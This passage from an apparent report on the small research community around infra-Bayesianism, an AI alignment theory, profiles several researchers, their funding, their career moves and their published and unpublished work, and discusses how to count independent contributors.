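Rapoport justified the effort in his Manifund appeal by calling the theory "notoriously tangled (but useful!)". He said he might stop if he burned out, fell ill or turned out to be worse at this kind of work than at pure mathematics. If infra-Bayesianism proved to be the wrong framework, he would drop the plan and try another one. Posting as Lorxus, he has also written about voting theory on LessWrong, and his staff profile mentions work on getting AI systems to reveal what they know. His current job at MATS is to support other people's research, so the theory's one clear independent contributor may have limited time for it.

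Ogren argues for taking physicalism seriously because it seems to help with several problems besides that of the covered camera, including what it means for two agents to want the same thing. He regards this as evidence that the theory has found something deep. A sceptic would reply that the solutions are only definitions until someone proves regret bounds for physicalist agents. Ogren's Alignment Forum profile lists no other post.

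Pathak was the first to comment on Kosoy's 2025 advertisement, where he asked to see the list of projects. The programme never ran, but by October 2026 he was at CORAL. He may have filled the third researcher post that Kosoy had tried and failed to fund through Manifund. He has not said publicly why he joined. He has also kept up other interests, and co-wrote a 2026 conference paper with four others on interpreting small language models.

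Gelb was interested in alignment as a second-year doctoral student at Rutgers University, long before her sequence came out. She wrote on her student page that she hoped eventually to do mathematical research that would make AI systems safer and easier to interpret. Parker and Garrod thanked her for her help with their videos in 2022, so she had known about infra-Bayesianism for almost three years before she published anything on it.

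Larsen moved towards forecasting and policy, but he does not seem to have attributed the change to infra-Bayesianism. Parker's Alignment Forum profile lists only the exercises. Parker and Garrod spent hundreds of hours on the theory and then published nothing more about it that is easy to find. It would be very useful to know why. They may have doubted the theory, failed to find a paid position or had other plans.

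### Work that a public count misses

Some of the best work may be private. Kosoy rated the unpublished project from her first MATS cohort above the three public ones. Vadim Weinstein worked on the agenda at ALTER but has no post on the topic page. The fellows Kosoy mentored in summer 2026 have had only a few months to write anything up. One or two of these people could already meet every part of the definition except publication, and including them would double or triple the current count of one.

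It is also impossible to tell from the record who would have contributed without the explainers, exercises or fellowships. ML Anthology's *Pathak, Vinayak* lists his papers back to 2020, including several on learning theory at leading conferences. He already had the skills that Kosoy's entry tests measure. Rapoport had finished a doctorate in mathematics and explained the theory to others within months of moving into the field, before Gelb's sequence existed. Both might have come to infra-Bayesianism through the original posts and papers alone. The 14 SPAR participants are the most likely to owe their start to a programme, since a mentor gave them the question, the background and a team.
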